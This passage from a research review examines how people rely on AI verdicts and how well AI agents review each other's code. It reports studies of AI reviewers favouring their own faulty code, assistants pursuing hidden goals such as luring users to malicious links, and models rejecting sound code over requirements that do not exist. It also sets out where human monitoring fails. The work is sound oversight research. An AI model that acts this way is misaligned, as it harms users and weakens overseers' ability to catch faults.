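| Dating | RSR | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

On the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 60% of the time when one AI dissented from a wrong majority. RSR also rose on the other tasks, from 0.42 to 0.75 on recidivism and from 0.32 to 0.65 on dating. However, dissent also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer when it was right.

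There were only two possible answers, so a dissenting AI always agreed with any participant who had disagreed with the majority. The dissent supported that participant's own answer as well as giving them a reason to doubt the majority. An overseer who hasn't formed a view of a code change wouldn't get that support from a dissenting agent, and might respond less strongly.

The evidence from five-AI panels is weaker. A single dissenter significantly reduced switching on recidivism, from 67% to 38%, and on dating, from 65% to 42%. The drop on income, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. A single dissenter did not significantly raise RSR in any task, but these RSR figures are based on few cases because the five trees were seldom all wrong together.

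When five AIs split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve after they saw the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload, which fits the fall in people's confidence on the income and recidivism tasks. But the majority may also have been little more accurate in these cases than people already were. Measuring how often the majority was right in those cases would help separate the two explanations.

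Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 88 of the participants, using panels of three.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies conflict partly because they emphasise different comparisons. Lu and colleagues compared agreement with having no second opinion, while Tsuchiya and Baba compared unanimous panels with split ones. If disagreement lowers reliance, people will rely more on a unanimous panel than on a split one, even if agreement does not raise reliance.

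But Tsuchiya and Baba also included single-AI groups, which allow a comparison much like Lu and colleagues'. Compared with one AI, RSR was 24 to 31 points lower with a unanimous panel and only 2 to 11 points higher with a split panel. By these figures, agreement moved people more than disagreement did, which is still nearly the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found.

Those figures could still exaggerate the effect of agreement, because the researchers did not assign unanimity at random. Three trees are most likely to be wrong together when a profile is misleading, such as that of a highly educated professional who earns little. A person who gets that case right may have guessed, and might defer to a single AI just as easily.

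Averaged over all cases, people did not rely on three AIs significantly more or less than on one. We would expect this result if people ignored the AIs' agreement and simply deferred to them more often on some kinds of case than on others, so this explanation is hard to dismiss.

Changes in confidence suggest the opposite. On all three tasks, confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice. Some participants also said they followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be right. Since each participant received a different random selection of trees, the same profile could produce a unanimous panel for one person and a split panel for another. Comparing people's responses to the same profile would remove much of the problem.

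In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual claims and policy questions with three GPT-4o agents, and randomly assigned whether the agents agreed with one another. In one group, all three agents argued against the participant's opinion, and in another, one argued against it while two supported it. On factual claims, participants' opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did.

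This is good evidence that the pattern of agreement affects people, since the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference. It doesn't isolate the effect of one dissenter, though, because the groups differed in how many agents opposed and supported the participant. The agents also took sides based on the participant's opinion, not the facts, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to change their minds.

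### When following a unanimous panel is reasonable

Even if agreement did cause people to give up right answers, they may have been following a sensible policy. Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently. When all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI.

Suppose a person who is right 64% of the time gives an answer and the panel contradicts it. If the person's errors are also independent, a unanimous panel is right in 88% of such cases and a two-to-one majority in 57%. Someone who can't tell when a unanimous panel is wrong would do best to switch to its answer every time, even though that means an RSR of 0.

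This policy is less attractive when the AIs share errors. Tsuchiya and Baba's trees all learned from the same 500 examples, so they were probably wrong together more often than independent AIs would be. On the income task, people switched 84% of the time when a unanimous panel contradicted them, yet their accuracy on unanimous cases did not improve. The averages suggest the panel was right in not much more than half of those disagreements. On the other two tasks, accuracy rose after unanimous advice, so following the panel was worthwhile.

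People therefore followed unanimous panels most on the task where doing so helped them least. That doesn't prove that they felt social pressure, and their average ratings of pressure from the AIs never exceeded 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people were partly conforming and partly counting votes. They point out that accuracy didn't keep rising with panel size, as it would have if people had simply followed the majority. But a majority of five AIs may be hardly more accurate than a majority of three if the AIs share errors, which weakens this argument.

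The rest of the conflict may come from how the studies presented the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to read an explanation from every AI, while Lu and colleagues' participants saw only answers and hurried. Agreement between three advisers is also stronger evidence than agreement between two, especially when one of the two is a mediocre crowd worker. In Lu and colleagues' best case, a matching opinion raised the chance that the AI was right only from 75% to 80%, so people lost little by ignoring it.

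### What these studies can tell us about endorsements

The results apply most directly to an overseer who compares separate fixes from two coding agents. An approval resembles a matching fix in some ways, since in both cases the overseer learns that a second AI has found nothing wrong with the result. But an assessor agent starts from the worker agent's output and may accept a mistake it would not have made on its own. Neither study tested this possibility or a general recommendation such as "This agent's work is nearly always sound."

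The effect of a second AI also depends on what the overseer sees. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, people over-relied on the AI less when they regularly saw it contradicted. An overseer who sees only changes that passed review doesn't see those disagreements. That situation is closer to the unanimous panels, whose results give less reason to expect that a second AI will make people more careful.

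People may also count agreement as confirmation when it adds very little. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants saw ten answers that one language model gave when asked who invented the light bulb. One participant said that the ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation". Differences between repeated answers can expose a model's uncertainty, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it ten times. The study was small and mostly recorded what people said, so it doesn't show how common this reaction is.

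Groups of AI agents can sway people even on questions without a right answer. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that several agents shifted people's opinions on social issues more than a single agent did, and that people felt more pressure to conform. An overseer deciding whether a change is too risky to release also makes a judgement that no test can settle. It is unknown whether approvals from several agents would put the same pressure on the overseer.

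Agreement that develops in front of the overseer may be especially persuasive. For a third group in Lee and Lee's experiment, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later. On factual claims, people in this group ended up more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter throughout. Some participants took the growing agreement as a sign that evidence was accumulating, while others suspected that the agents were following each other or a script. A reviewing agent that objects to a change and then approves it could produce either reaction. The approval deserves some weight if the worker agent fixed the fault in between, but if the reviewer merely gave in, the overseer has learned nothing new about the code.

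## Human checkers who see an AI's verdict

An assessor agent's report can contain a verdict, the reasoning behind it, a confidence figure and the evidence the agent found. A few experiments have measured how often people judged correctly with and without such reports. In all of these experiments, the AI commented on one item at a time and never vouched for another agent's general reliability.

### Fact-checking an AI's sentences

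Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* comes closest to the case of an overseer reading an AI's endorsement. It used 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already determined whether each sentence was accurate. A second AI, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran this AI 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

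This fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences in the full set correctly, while crowd workers without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers compared displays on these 280 sentences, so the results describe people working with an assessor that is often wrong.

Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, rated the sentences. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw a "debate", in which one report argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued it was inaccurate. The table gives accuracy for the main displays.

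| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant change | 84% | Significantly lower |
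| Verdict and confidence | No significant change | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
| Verdict alone | No significant change | Significantly higher | No significant change |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The study also gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row.

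People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 15 percentage points more accurate than people with no help when the AI was right, but about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong, which is a strong form of over-reliance. People who saw only the search results and quotations were 8 points more accurate than those with no help when the AI was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong.

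The researchers suggest the quotations may be useful even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the AI fact-checker finds a page with the correct opening date of a bridge but misreads the sentence it is checking. A person who sees only the quotation can compare the two dates, but a person who also sees "Accurate" and a fluent explanation already has an answer and needs a reason to reject it. Selecting the quotations also seems to matter, since raw search results took people the longest to read and did not improve their accuracy.

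Carelessness doesn't explain the over-reliance well. The display warned people that the information could be misleading, and they spent longer on each sentence when they had any form of help. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to people's hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unassisted people's accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was then somewhat higher, at 67.1%, but people who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse.

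### The price of hiding the verdict

Hiding the verdict led people to make less use of the AI when it was right. They rated 79.3% of those sentences correctly when they saw only quotations, compared with 86% when they also saw the reasoning and verdict. If the effects stayed the same size, showing all three would produce more correct ratings overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

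The AI fact-checker was well above that level on the full set. On sentences where it was more confident, some of the fuller displays beat quotations alone, but the AI by itself was more accurate than the people it was helping. Overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of people with quotations decided the other 280. It was 89.3% when the people had no help. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

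In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at fact-checking with practice, and quotations no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Those without help rated 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, and the full display, including confidence, lowered this to 70.0%. This result matters for oversight because an overseer who reviews an agent's work every day probably resembles these practised raters more than the earlier ones.

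Even in the first round, the evidence for using quotations instead of a full report was incomplete. Quotations beat no assistance, the debate, and the display of verdict and confidence, but their lead over the reasoning and verdict, 73.3% to 69.8%, was not statistically significant. The evidence that a full report misleads people when it is wrong is much stronger than the evidence that quotations are the best replacement.

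### Comments on translations

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) found a similar difference between assessments and evidence. They recruited 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish and asked them to imagine sending Covid-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share; half needed a bilingual person to review them first. Participants believed a machine had produced the translations, but the researchers had planted errors in reference translations.

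Each participant judged a translation first alone and then with one of four kinds of feedback. Two kinds assessed the translation directly, either with coloured marks on suspected errors or with a short written assessment by a language model. The other two gave participants something to compare, either the Spanish text translated back into English or a table of questions about the guidance, with answers taken from the original and from the back-translation.

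| Feedback | Final accuracy | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every kind of report except the marks improved accuracy significantly. The written assessment corrected some mistakes, but it also led people to abandon more right answers than any other kind did. Participants rated both the written assessment and the table of questions 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, so their ratings did not reveal this difference.

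The marks were of limited use because they appeared on Spanish words that the participants could not read. When the marking tool found nothing, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors", which is a clear endorsement. The accuracy figures combine those cases with the ones where the tool marked something. They also don't show whether people who gave up a right answer had received bad feedback or had misread good feedback.

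An earlier study tested whether people notice errors that an AI has missed. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark errors in German translations, nearly all machine-made, and then score each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool running on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors, and the translators could keep, change or delete its marks. The researchers also planted errors and deliberately left them unmarked.

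The AI had missed these planted faults, but the translators marked 71% of them when they had the AI's marks, compared with 56% without. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that an AI's report always makes people stop looking.

Their scores showed the opposite pattern. Translators who worked alone scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those who saw AI marks. The AI had usually marked errors in the original too, so one more error may have made less difference to the score. An overseer who decides from an overall impression might respond the same way.

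The study's planted faults were probably easier to catch than a flaw in an approved code change, for two reasons. Some of the faults were absurd, such as a sentence about a postponed meeting that broke into "squirrels are never". The tool also tended to mark too much, averaging 1.5 marks per passage, compared with 0.45 from translators working alone. Checkers have to read a passage to correct its marks, but they can accept an approval without reading what was approved, because there are no marks to correct.

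When the tool marked nothing, the translators usually added no marks either. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool missed few errors. But omission errors would produce the same pattern, and these unmarked passages most resemble approved work.

With the AI's help, the translators ended up with 1.63 marks per passage, much closer to the AI's figure than to their unassisted colleagues'. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers, also found that people's labels on subjective questions moved towards an AI's suggestions. The workers became more confident but no faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels to grade the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a company estimates its reviewing agent's false pass rate from the decisions of overseers who saw the agent's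 verdicts, the agent could look more accurate partly because the overseers followed it.

### Two suggested answers, or smaller questions

The fact-checking and translation studies each used one kind of task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions of many kinds for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, including science problems, questions about long stories, and transcripts of an AI assistant that people had to check for suspicious behavior. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On most questions, it answered the question itself rather than assessing someone else's work.

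The comparison of two forms of help covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model got 46 of them right and 76 wrong. In the first form, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the model divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked people for the rest. It then combined both sets of answers into a final answer.

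| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Two suggested answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Accuracy could rise even when the main answer was wrong because the AI's other suggestion was sometimes correct.

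Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Accepting the wrong suggestions didn't measurably reduce their accuracy, because most people without help got those questions wrong too. Without help, DeepMind's raters were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong, so they had far more correct judgements to lose. A rough calculation from the published margins of error also suggests that chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 17.4 and 5.3.

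Dividing the question into smaller ones removed the asymmetry, but mainly because it did not help in either case. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points where the AI was right and rose by 1.2 where it was wrong, and neither change was significant. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of over-reliance to people not seeing the model's answers, but the interface they describe displayed its proposed answers. The model also handled about 80% of the smaller questions and wrote every final answer, so the result provides little evidence about whether people would defer less if they had to make the decision themselves.

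Seventeen of the 122 questions were about an AI's conduct, the closest this study comes to oversight. In some transcripts, an assistant pursued a hidden goal, such as persuading the user to click on a suspicious link. Individual accuracy on these 17 rose from 51% without help to 69% with two suggested answers, while the model alone was right on 14 (82%). The question was yes-or-no, so people presumably read a case for each side, as in DeepMind's debate. The sample is too small to show whether this display works better for judging conduct.

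Dividing the question failed on all 17. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model wrote ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. A reviewing agent that splits a code change into parts could similarly miss what the overseer wanted to know and still return a full list of completed checks.

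The model's confidence didn't predict its accuracy on these tasks either. Across 306 transcripts from the three collections, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as chance. DeepMind's division of labour relied on a confidence score that did track accuracy. If an assessor agent is equally sure of its right and wrong verdicts about another agent's conduct, an overseer can't use its confidence to decide which verdicts to check.

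### Recommendations on court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a study with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, in which an AI judged human work. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. In debt cases, the company that bought the debt must still meet legal requirements, such as proving the date of the last payment. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check them. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely. Another 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

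The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that read the filings and marked each requirement as satisfied or not satisfied. It added an explanation with quotations linked to the original page. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The students used the assistant in half of the reviews.

Reviewers with the assistant judged 93.7% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88.4% for those without it, and worked 25.9% faster. The assistant alone would have been right about 92.7% of the time, so reviewers using it did at least as well as the assistant itself. DeepMind's assisted raters did worse than their AI alone on the full set of sentences.

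Worledge and colleagues compared how assisted and unassisted reviewers handled the requirements that the assistant got wrong. Assisted reviewers caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unassisted reviewers judged correctly. The assistant's correct recommendations prevented more errors than its wrong ones caused.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Readers can use the published rates to calculate how many errors of each kind the two groups made in 204 case reviews.

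| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Sound requirements rejected, out of 1,339 | About 144 | About 76 |

The catch rate rose from 75% to 84%. Six of the eight extra catches involved one requirement, that the company not ask for more than it claimed in its original complaint. On proof of the debtor's address, assisted reviewers missed one more defect than unassisted reviewers. The higher catch rate is encouraging but based on few cases. The evidence for the drop in false alarms is much stronger, though that drop matters less to an overseer who mainly worries about approving faulty work.

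The time limit may also have favoured the assistant. If a reviewer ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, so any defect among them would count as missed. Reviewers without the assistant were slower and so probably ran out of time more often. But real court staff have less than half as long, and the assistant might help them find defects they would otherwise not have time to reach. The students used it for only one afternoon, so the experiment could not measure any habit of trusting it that might develop over months. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

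### Gains and losses on one scale

The next table compares the studies by the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people saw the AI's output.

| Task and display | What the AI judged | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, reasoning and verdict | An AI's sentences | +15 | About −16 |
| Fact-checking, quotations only | An AI's sentences | +8 | +3, not significant |
| Mixed questions, two suggested answers | Mostly nothing; an AI's conduct in 17 of 122 | +17 | +5, not significant |
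| Mixed questions, smaller questions | The same | −8, not significant | +1, not significant |
| Court files, cited recommendations | Human filings | +6 to +10 | A loss of less than 50 |
| Translation, marked errors | Mostly machine translations | No comparable figure | +15 on planted faults |

The range for the court files is wide because it comes from the overall figures: the assistant was right 92.7% of the time, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, and reviewers caught more than half of its mistakes. The translation figure covers only faults the AI left unmarked. Ki and colleagues tested an AI's comments on supposed machine output, but their results don't separate correct from mistaken feedback.

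A display improves average accuracy when the gains outweigh the losses:

change in accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

Here a is the share of items the AI gets right, G is the gain on those items and L is the loss on the others. With a gain of about 15 points and a loss of about 16, showing checkers the AI's reasoning and verdict, as DeepMind did, would help whenever the AI was right more than roughly 53% of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, so the display raised average accuracy by about 2.5 points even though it caused clear over-reliance. The increase was not significant.

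In the court study, the assistant was wrong on only about 7% of requirements. By the same formula, even if its wrong recommendations had reduced reviewers' accuracy on those requirements as much as wrong verdicts reduced the accuracy of DeepMind's raters, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 1.2 points. The good result could therefore come mostly from the assistant's accuracy and little from better judgement by the reviewers. The linked quotations may have helped reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes, but every assisted reviewer had them, so the experiment can't show how much. In DeepMind's study, quotations did not protect people who also saw the reasoning and verdict.

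Whether the AI judged a machine's work or a person's does little to explain why the results differ. The largest measured loss and the clearest improvement in catching missed faults both come from studies of machine output. The studies also differ in how accurate the AI was, how well people could do the task alone, and how much the display left for them to work out. Any of these could matter more than who or what produced the work.

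In the column for wrong verdicts, DeepMind's figures also average two kinds of mistake. An AI can call a false sentence accurate (a false pass) or a true sentence inaccurate (a false alarm). People might resist false alarms about things they know and still let false passes through, or the reverse. The difference matters to an overseer. In software review, a false alarm usually means another round of work, while a false pass can let a defect reach customers.

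Time spent is a poor substitute for these counts. The law students worked a quarter faster with the assistant and missed fewer defects. DeepMind's raters spent longer on each sentence when they had the reasoning and verdict, but accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

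## Code review when both author and reviewer are AI

AI agents already review each other's code on a large scale, and much of this happens in public. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, records who reviewed each change and when. Those records don't show how closely anyone read the code or whether the code was sound. Experiments can measure both, but each published experiment has tested only part of the process.

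### From pull request to merge

On GitHub, the worker agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project. The overseer can see the agent's description of the changes, the lines it added and deleted, and the results of any automatic tests. The account name or a standard line in the description often identifies the product that wrote the code.

An AI reviewer may post its first comments within minutes. It can attach them to particular lines, and it submits its review as an approval, a request for changes or a plain comment. Some products also sort their comments. CodeRabbit, which only reviews code, uses headings such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" and "Nitpick". The worker agent may then revise the change, and the reviewer may review it again.

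An overseer who arrives later sees the code, the test results and the AI's review together. They can merge the change, ask for more work or close the pull request. If they merge without writing a review, there is no sign of whether they read the code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted reviews on 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. About 61% had no review at all. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from AI, 10% only from people and 31% from both. Overall, 84% of the pull requests had no review from a person.

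In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person had reviewed about 30% of each kind, so the neglect is mostly not specific to agents' code. But when a person reviewed an agent's pull request, an AI had also reviewed it 81% of the time, compared with 46% for pull requests written by people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing check, versus fewer than 2% on human-written pull requests.

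These counts depend heavily on definitions. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used the same dataset but looked only at closed pull requests in more popular projects. Of those 11,048 pull requests, 1,249 (11%) had no human comment. A person may still have looked at a pull request that had no formal human review.

### How often AI reviews AI

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) gives the largest count of pull requests both written and reviewed by AI. It covers public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified AI products by their official accounts or by standard text in their posts. Of 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number of such cases rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

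The total is a minimum, because the method misses products that leave no recognisable trace. The percentage is less certain, because the method may miss AI authors more often than AI reviewers. In the more popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, an AI had reviewed about 35% of agents' pull requests.

In 84% of the cases that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found, a product had reviewed its own work. Most of these cases involved GitHub's Copilot, which reviewed 96% of the Copilot pull requests that had an AI review. OpenAI's Codex reviewed 54% of its own such pull requests, and other products reviewed nearly all of those by Claude Code and Cursor.

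In these reviews, Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin averaged 1.80 and 1.09, and Amazon Q 8.08 and 4.94. Codex commented about equally on both. Comment counts are the study's nearest measure of how favourable the reviews were, but they can't establish this, and the study did not count approvals.

The larger number of comments on a product's own work is only weak evidence against favouritism. The typical pull request received similar treatment whether or not it was the product's own work. Most of the gap came from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, which may have been larger or worse. A reviewer can also make many minor suggestions and still approve the work.

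The data don't show how models review code from their own family, because one product may run several models and two products may share one. Cuadron and Gupta's finding that GPT reviewers were more lenient with their own faulty code is better evidence on this point. GitHub's records also don't show whether a product reviewed its code in the same conversation where it wrote it, which is where self-attribution bias would arise.

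CodeRabbit labelled 49% of its comments on Copilot's pull requests as potential issues, compared with 30% of those on Codex's. Copilot's code may have had more faults, people may have given Copilot different work, or CodeRabbit may have responded to the code's style. An experimenter would have to submit the same change under different authors' names to separate these explanations.

The data also leave out human reviews and merge decisions, so they can't show what people did next. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite other research in which developers accepted only a minority of CodeRabbit's suggestions, and adopted AI suggestions on agents' pull requests far less often than suggestions from humans. People evidently don't follow every AI criticism, but they might be much less selective about AI approvals, which require no extra work.

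### People who review a lot of agent code

People approve agents' code more often as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

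Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for this is habituation, in which people inspect code less after repeated good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned how reliable the agents were would approve more but inspect just as closely.

This argument is weak because the study measured comments, not how carefully reviewers inspected the code. If the agents' code had improved, a careful reviewer would also have found less to comment on. All four agents the study compared received updates during the period. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months. This counts against a general drift towards leniency, but it would also be expected if only the agents had improved.

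The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it is a poor measure of time spent reading. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether people missed more faults. They also did not separate out pull requests that an AI had already reviewed, so the rise in approvals can't be attributed to AI endorsements.

### How well AI reviewers separate sound code from faulty code

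An overseer who relies on an AI reviewer needs to know its false pass rate and its false rejection rate (the share of sound changes it rejects). *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All of them had passed a standard benchmark's tests. After applying stricter tests and rechecking every result, the researchers classed 55 as faulty and 35 as sound.

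Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. Opus 5.5 is the most capable of the three and Haiku 5.5 the smallest. The reviewers could read the bug report and the project's code and run their own tests. They were told to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

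| Reviewer | False pass rate at low, medium and high effort | False rejection rate at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

Effort made more difference than the choice of model. Raising Haiku from low to high effort stopped 15 more faulty patches. Replacing Haiku with Opus at high effort stopped only three more and raised the average cost of a review from less than one cent to 12 cents. Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. Only the Opus part of the study was preregistered. Each model reviewed each patch just once per setting, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

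Using two of these models together would help less than their separate results suggest. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both stopped the same 22 faulty patches. Opus alone stopped another seven, and Haiku alone another five. If a team required approval from both, 21 of the 55 faulty patches would still pass, compared with about 13 if the two models' errors were independent. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.57, near the top of the range found in studies of other tasks. A reviewing model from another company might have shared fewer errors.

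The study may overstate the false pass rates, because some of the stricter tests check behaviour that the bug report never asked for. A language model assessed this and rated the tested behaviour as clearly required by the report for only 6 of the 55 faulty patches, and as not required for 32. With those 32 excluded, Opus at high effort approved 8 of the remaining 23 (35%) and Haiku approved 11 (48%). These rates are lower, but they still leave many faulty patches for an overseer to catch. Two of the study's three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review, so their conclusion that no setting makes it a strong gate against faulty patches runs against their interest.

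Across all models and settings, the reviewers passed faulty patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written feedback named the defect. In some of these cases the reviewer may reasonably have decided that the bug report didn't require the behaviour at issue. But an overseer would have had to read the feedback, and not just the word "pass", to have a chance to disagree.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite tendency in five older models. The models had to judge whether code met its description without running it. The test used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution.

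Asking for more detail made most of the models stricter. When GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct solutions in one set of tasks. When it also had to explain its answer and fix any code it rejected, it rejected 73%. In a larger set, the figure rose from 36% to 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became stricter, but the increase was smaller. Across all the models, in 48% of the explanations for wrong rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an example that would prove it. In another 14%, the model said the code broke a requirement that the task did not contain.

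The next table uses both studies to show how much a verdict should change the odds of a fault.

| Reviewer and material | Faulty work approved | Sound work rejected | Approval multiplies the odds by | Rejection multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, high effort, Django patches | 45% | 6% | 0.48 | 9.5 |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort, Django patches | 78% | 6% | 0.83 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, short tasks | 2% | 26% | 0.03 | 3.7 |
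| GPT-4o, explanation and fix, short tasks | 0% | 73% | 0 | 1.4 |

An approval from Opus roughly halves the odds of a fault, while one from the much older GPT-4o cuts them to about a thirtieth. GPT-4o isn't the better reviewer, because it was checking for faults in short functions, while Opus was checking for faults in Django that a set of tests had already missed. A rejection from Opus is strong evidence of a fault, but one from GPT-4o with the longer instructions is very weak evidence, since it also rejected most of the sound code.

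Opus 5.5 approved 45% of the faulty code here, compared with 77% in Cuadron and Gupta's study. Even at the lower rate, an overseer who catches 80% of faults alone would have to catch 56% of the faults Opus 5.5 missed for the two together to catch 80%.

### Code that carries an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review code that they believe an AI wrote, by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes per file. Two of the files contained passages labelled as AI-generated, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all of the original code, and the researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

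Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. The length of their eye movements between fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short movements as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

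That conclusion depends on the length of eye movements, which is a rough measure. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes eye movements of the same length but has a second chance to notice a fault. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. In their own experiment, they planted faults in all four files but did not count how many the participants found, so they can't show whether looking longer helped.

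Besides identifying the author, the label highlighted the passage and supplied the prompt, which 14 participants said they had used in their review. Five checked the code against the prompt as a requirement, seven used it to understand the code, and two did both. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from having more to read and compare, rather than from suspicion of AI.

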